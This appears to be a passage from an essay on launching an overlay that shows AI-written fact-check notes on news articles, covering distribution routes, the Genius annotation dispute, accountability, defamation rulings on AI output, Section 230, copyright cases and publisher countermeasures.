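Ad blockers show that a great many people will install a browser extension, but an ad blocker works as well for its first user as for its millionth. The same is true of an overlay that shows AI notes without a vote, while an overlay that shows notes only after readers approve them needs enough users to vote.

### Extension, browser, aggregator or publisher

A browser extension is the obvious way to start because it doesn't need publishers' permission. The other routes reach far more people, but someone else controls each of them.

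A browser maker could show notes to everyone who uses its browser. Google tried something similar in 2009 with Sidewiki, which let people comment beside any page through Google's toolbar, but closed it two years later. In 2016 a W3C executive told Dale that a web standard for annotation was coming, and Dale thought it would almost certainly put the feature into every major browser. The standard came out in 2017, but the major browsers did not add a public layer of notes. The obstacle is probably commercial, since a browser maker has little to gain from a dispute with the newspapers its users read.

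News aggregators, the apps and sites that collect headlines from many papers, look more promising to me than browsers would to a publisher's lawyer.

An aggregator can put a note under the headline itself, where most people stop reading. Its users include readers of rival papers, so people who disagree would vote on the same notes. The TrustNet extension was designed to provide part of this benefit from outside the aggregator, by checking the links on a page and fading those that a trusted assessor has called inaccurate. But an aggregator depends on publishers for its material, and a large paper could threaten to leave over notes it disliked.

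Publishers have used annotation themselves, mostly on what politicians say. The Washington Post used Genius to annotate transcripts of speeches and interviews during the 2016 campaign (Poynter, 2016), and the American broadcaster NPR built its own tool for putting notes in a text. Readers need no extra software to see these notes, and the publisher is responsible for every one. But a newspaper that annotates a candidate's speech is unlikely to let outsiders annotate its own reporting.

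Courting publishers can also undermine an overlay, because one that is lenient with its partners no longer serves its main purpose. According to Digital Content Next, Genius deliberately made its annotator work differently on the New York Times' site while it hoped to work with the paper, and did not offer individuals the same treatment.

### The quarrel over Genius

Ella Dawson, who handled social media for the TED conference, also wrote a personal blog about living with herpes, where she approved every comment before it appeared. In March 2016 she asked Genius to switch off its annotator on her site. Genius refused, and users covered her post about the refusal with annotations.

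She wanted a way to report abusive notes and a way for sites to opt out. Katherine Clark, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, then wrote to Genius's chief executive, Tom Lehman, about the potential for abuse. Lehman denied that Genius enabled abuse, but the company added a "report abuse" button (Ingram 2016, *Genius*). The company never agreed to an opt-out, arguing that publishers would use it to cut off conversations they disagreed with. Two outside developers released tools that let bloggers block the annotator anyway.

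Genius's defenders replied that readers may comment on whatever they read. Gawker's *The Outrage Over People Potentially Being Mean on News Genius Isn't News* (2016) called it a basic premise of the internet that people who dislike a piece of writing may publish their opinion elsewhere. Readers do have that freedom, but the defence does not address where the criticism appears. A hostile review on another site reaches that site's readers, while a note on the page reaches the author's own readers in the middle of the author's sentence, though only those who chose to install the software.

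This seems a good reason to let personal blogs opt out. One experienced Genius user proposed not annotating any page whose owner disables or controls comments. That rule is sensible for private individuals but would be bad for newspapers, because the most careless ones would opt out first. Newspapers also publish criticism of other people every day without asking permission. A news overlay can avoid most of the conflict by covering only a published list of news organisations and by taking extra care with notes about private people who appear in the stories.

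### Who stands behind an AI's note

LessWrong faced a newer version of the dispute when it tested AI-written explanations of technical terms, which popped up over words in people's posts. Authors could approve or edit the explanations, and readers could choose to see unapproved ones too. One user objected to any site adding AI text to a person's post without their consent. The user argued that people's reputations suffer when they write something false, but nobody's reputation is at stake when an AI does. A small "AI-generated" label might not make clear that the post's author had nothing to do with the text.

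A member of the site's team answered that both the team and they personally were responsible. The user accepted this for the feature as a whole but not for each statement, since nobody on the team had read them all. Another user added that being willing to read complaints does not make someone accountable.

The objection is stronger against an overlay that publishes notes automatically. DiResta's election bot answers it because a named person approves every note. A vote answers it only partly, since raters have at least read the note but are usually anonymous and lose little if it is wrong. An operator can come closer to answering it by putting a named editor in charge and publishing how often the notes turn out to be wrong.

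### What a right of reply can fix

Newspapers could also have the right to reply in the same card as the note, so that readers see both sides. A reporter could explain, for example, that a figure came from a document the model couldn't open. But replying would take staff time. The cautious model from the earlier example produces 40 correct notes and 20 wrong ones per 100 articles. If the overlay showed them all, editors at a newspaper that publishes 200 articles a day would have 120 notes a day to read, 40 of them wrong. At ten minutes per note, that is 20 hours of work a day for a service they never asked for. OpenErrata's critics made the same complaint about a single comment.

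An appeal helps more, provided that a person decides it quickly. The operator could hide a note as soon as the newspaper sends evidence against it, such as a recording or a court file, and rule within a day. Hiding notes whenever a newspaper denies them without evidence would let any newspaper veto them. Sending the newspaper each note before readers see it would also be fairer, at least for stories that aren't urgent. These measures don't resolve the objections of people who want no notes on their pages at all.

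### When a wrong note damages a reputation

The most serious legal risk is defamation, roughly a false statement of fact that harms the reputation of an identifiable person or company. A note such as "County records give 21,870 votes, not zero" carries little risk even if it contains a small error, but "The reporter invented this figure" is dangerous if the reporter didn't invent it.

A German court has ruled on a product similar to AI-written notes. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court held Google directly liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results (case 26 O 869/26), according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* (2026). When people searched for either of two Munich publishers with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the summary wrongly linked the company to fraud. AI Overviews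 still gave similar answers after the publishers had sent Google a formal warning.

Search engines usually have some protection because they send people to pages they don't control, as ASIS International (2026) explains. The Munich judges decided that the summary did more than that because it combined material from several sources into a new answer, with a structure none of them had, according to PPC Land. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this and called the summary "a self-contained statement", Connor reported for Deutsche Welle.

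An AI note is also a new text made from several sources with links underneath, so the same reasoning could easily apply to an overlay. Printing "AI can make mistakes" on every card would then be no defence in Germany. But the decision is a temporary injunction from a court of first instance, as the University of Technology Sydney (2026) points out. It wasn't final when issued, and Google said it would appeal. No court seems to have ruled on an AI note that wrongly called a news report false.

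American law is less settled. In May 2025 a court in Georgia dismissed a radio host's claim over a false ChatGPT answer, partly because OpenAI had warned that the model makes mistakes. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, makes a stronger claim of damage. It sued Google in March 2025, alleging that customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI wrongly said that the state's attorney general was suing the company. PPC Land counted at least six American defamation suits over AI output in two years.

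A large newspaper would probably count as a public figure in the US, so to win a defamation suit it would have to prove that the operator knew the note was false or seriously doubted that it was true. This is hard to prove if no person read the note before it appeared. It becomes much easier if the newspaper has sent evidence and the operator has left the note up, which is another reason to handle appeals quickly.

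### Section 230 and the operator's own model

Section 230, a 1996 US law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A volunteer's note on an overlay fits this description well, so the newspaper could sue the volunteer but usually not the overlay's operator. Courts have generally extended the protection to a service's choice of which contributions to display, but a federal appeals court took a narrower view in 2024 in a case about TikTok's recommendations.

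The protection doesn't cover information that the service helped to create or develop. If the operator's own model wrote the note, it is hard to argue that somebody else provided it. The argument for protection is that a model only rearranges what it finds on other people's pages, as a search engine does. That argument is plausible when a note accurately repeats a false claim from a linked source, but weak when the model made the mistake itself. No US appeals court appears to have settled the question.

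If an outside developer's AI writes a note, the operator could argue under Section 230 that the note came from another provider. The developer could not make that argument. X could therefore be better protected for other people's AI notes than for those written by its own Community Writer. An operator who wants to rely on Section 230 has a reason to let outsiders write the notes, but this conflicts with the need to write most of the early ones itself.

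### Storing the text and changing the page

Copyright matters when the overlay copies an article and when it alters the page. American fair-use law and European quotation exceptions exist to allow uses such as quoting one sentence to correct it. Keeping the full text of every article on a server is much harder to justify, particularly if the text came from behind a paywall through a subscriber's browser. Ingram reported that in 2016, as Genius was preparing to sell advertising, some people suggested that its reproduction of other sites' content could infringe copyright. An overlay can reduce the risk by deleting everything after the check except fingerprints of the text, the disputed passage and a few words on either side of it.

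The second point is before the courts in Germany. Axel Springer, which publishes the newspapers Bild and Die Welt, has been fighting Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, since 2015. Springer first sued for unfair competition and lost in a final ruling in April 2018. In 2019 it sued again, claiming that the ad blocker unlawfully changes its websites' code, according to the European IP Helpdesk (2024). Two Hamburg courts rejected the claim, and the higher one held in 2023 that changing how a page displays in the browser is not an infringing adaptation of its code.

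On 31 July 2025 the Federal Court of Justice overturned that judgment and sent the case back to Hamburg, as heise online's *Copyright* reported. According to FSFE (2025), a group that campaigns for free software, the court held that copyright may protect a website's bytecode, the intermediate code that a browser turns into instructions for the computer, as a computer program, and that an extension which alters it may infringe the publisher's rights. The court did not decide that ad blockers are illegal. The Hamburg judges must now establish which code the ad blocker affects, whether copyright protects it and what might justify the interference, as TCI Law's *Ad‑blockers infringing, cheat software not* explains. eyeo's *German court decision* adds that they must check whether Springer owns the code at all, since parts of it are open source or belong to companies such as Google. Eyeo presents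 the ruling as a technicality, but it is the defendant and has an interest in doing so. No new Hamburg judgment seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The Springer dispute centres on the structures a browser builds in memory to display a page, according to LexBlog. An overlay that inserts cards or underlines also changes one of these structures. It removes no advertising, so a publisher would have less money at stake, but the copyright argument doesn't depend on advertising. If Springer wins, an overlay in Germany may need a design that doesn't change the page. It could show its notes in a separate panel beside the article, each with a short quotation to identify the sentence, but readers would lose the convenience of notes in the text.

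### How publishers might respond

A newspaper can obstruct an overlay without going to court. It can block automated visitors, as many official websites do, so that the operator's server can't fetch the article, or put more of the text behind a paywall. It can also keep changing the structure of its pages, which breaks software that relies on the headline or date being in a particular place, or run a script that detects and removes the inserted cards.

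None of these is a complete defence. The extension can read whatever the subscriber's browser displays, a text quote selector still works after most layout changes, and a page's script can't easily remove a panel that isn't part of the page. But every countermeasure takes the operator programming time, and a small project could run out long before a large publisher does.

Publishers already have reason to be suspicious of AI companies, because AI summaries in search results reduce visits to news sites. An overlay, by contrast, appears only when somebody has opened the article, and its notes link to other reporting.

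Some newspapers might even want their articles checked. The operator could let newsrooms run the same checker on drafts, when a wrong date or misplaced decimal point takes a minute to fix and embarrasses nobody. False alarms would also do less harm there than in public, because the reporter has notes and recordings that the model lacks. Local newspapers with few copy-editors would probably gain most. The operator should offer the draft check to every newspaper on the same terms, and using it should not affect which notes readers see after publication, because otherwise the operator would be selling protection from its own criticism.
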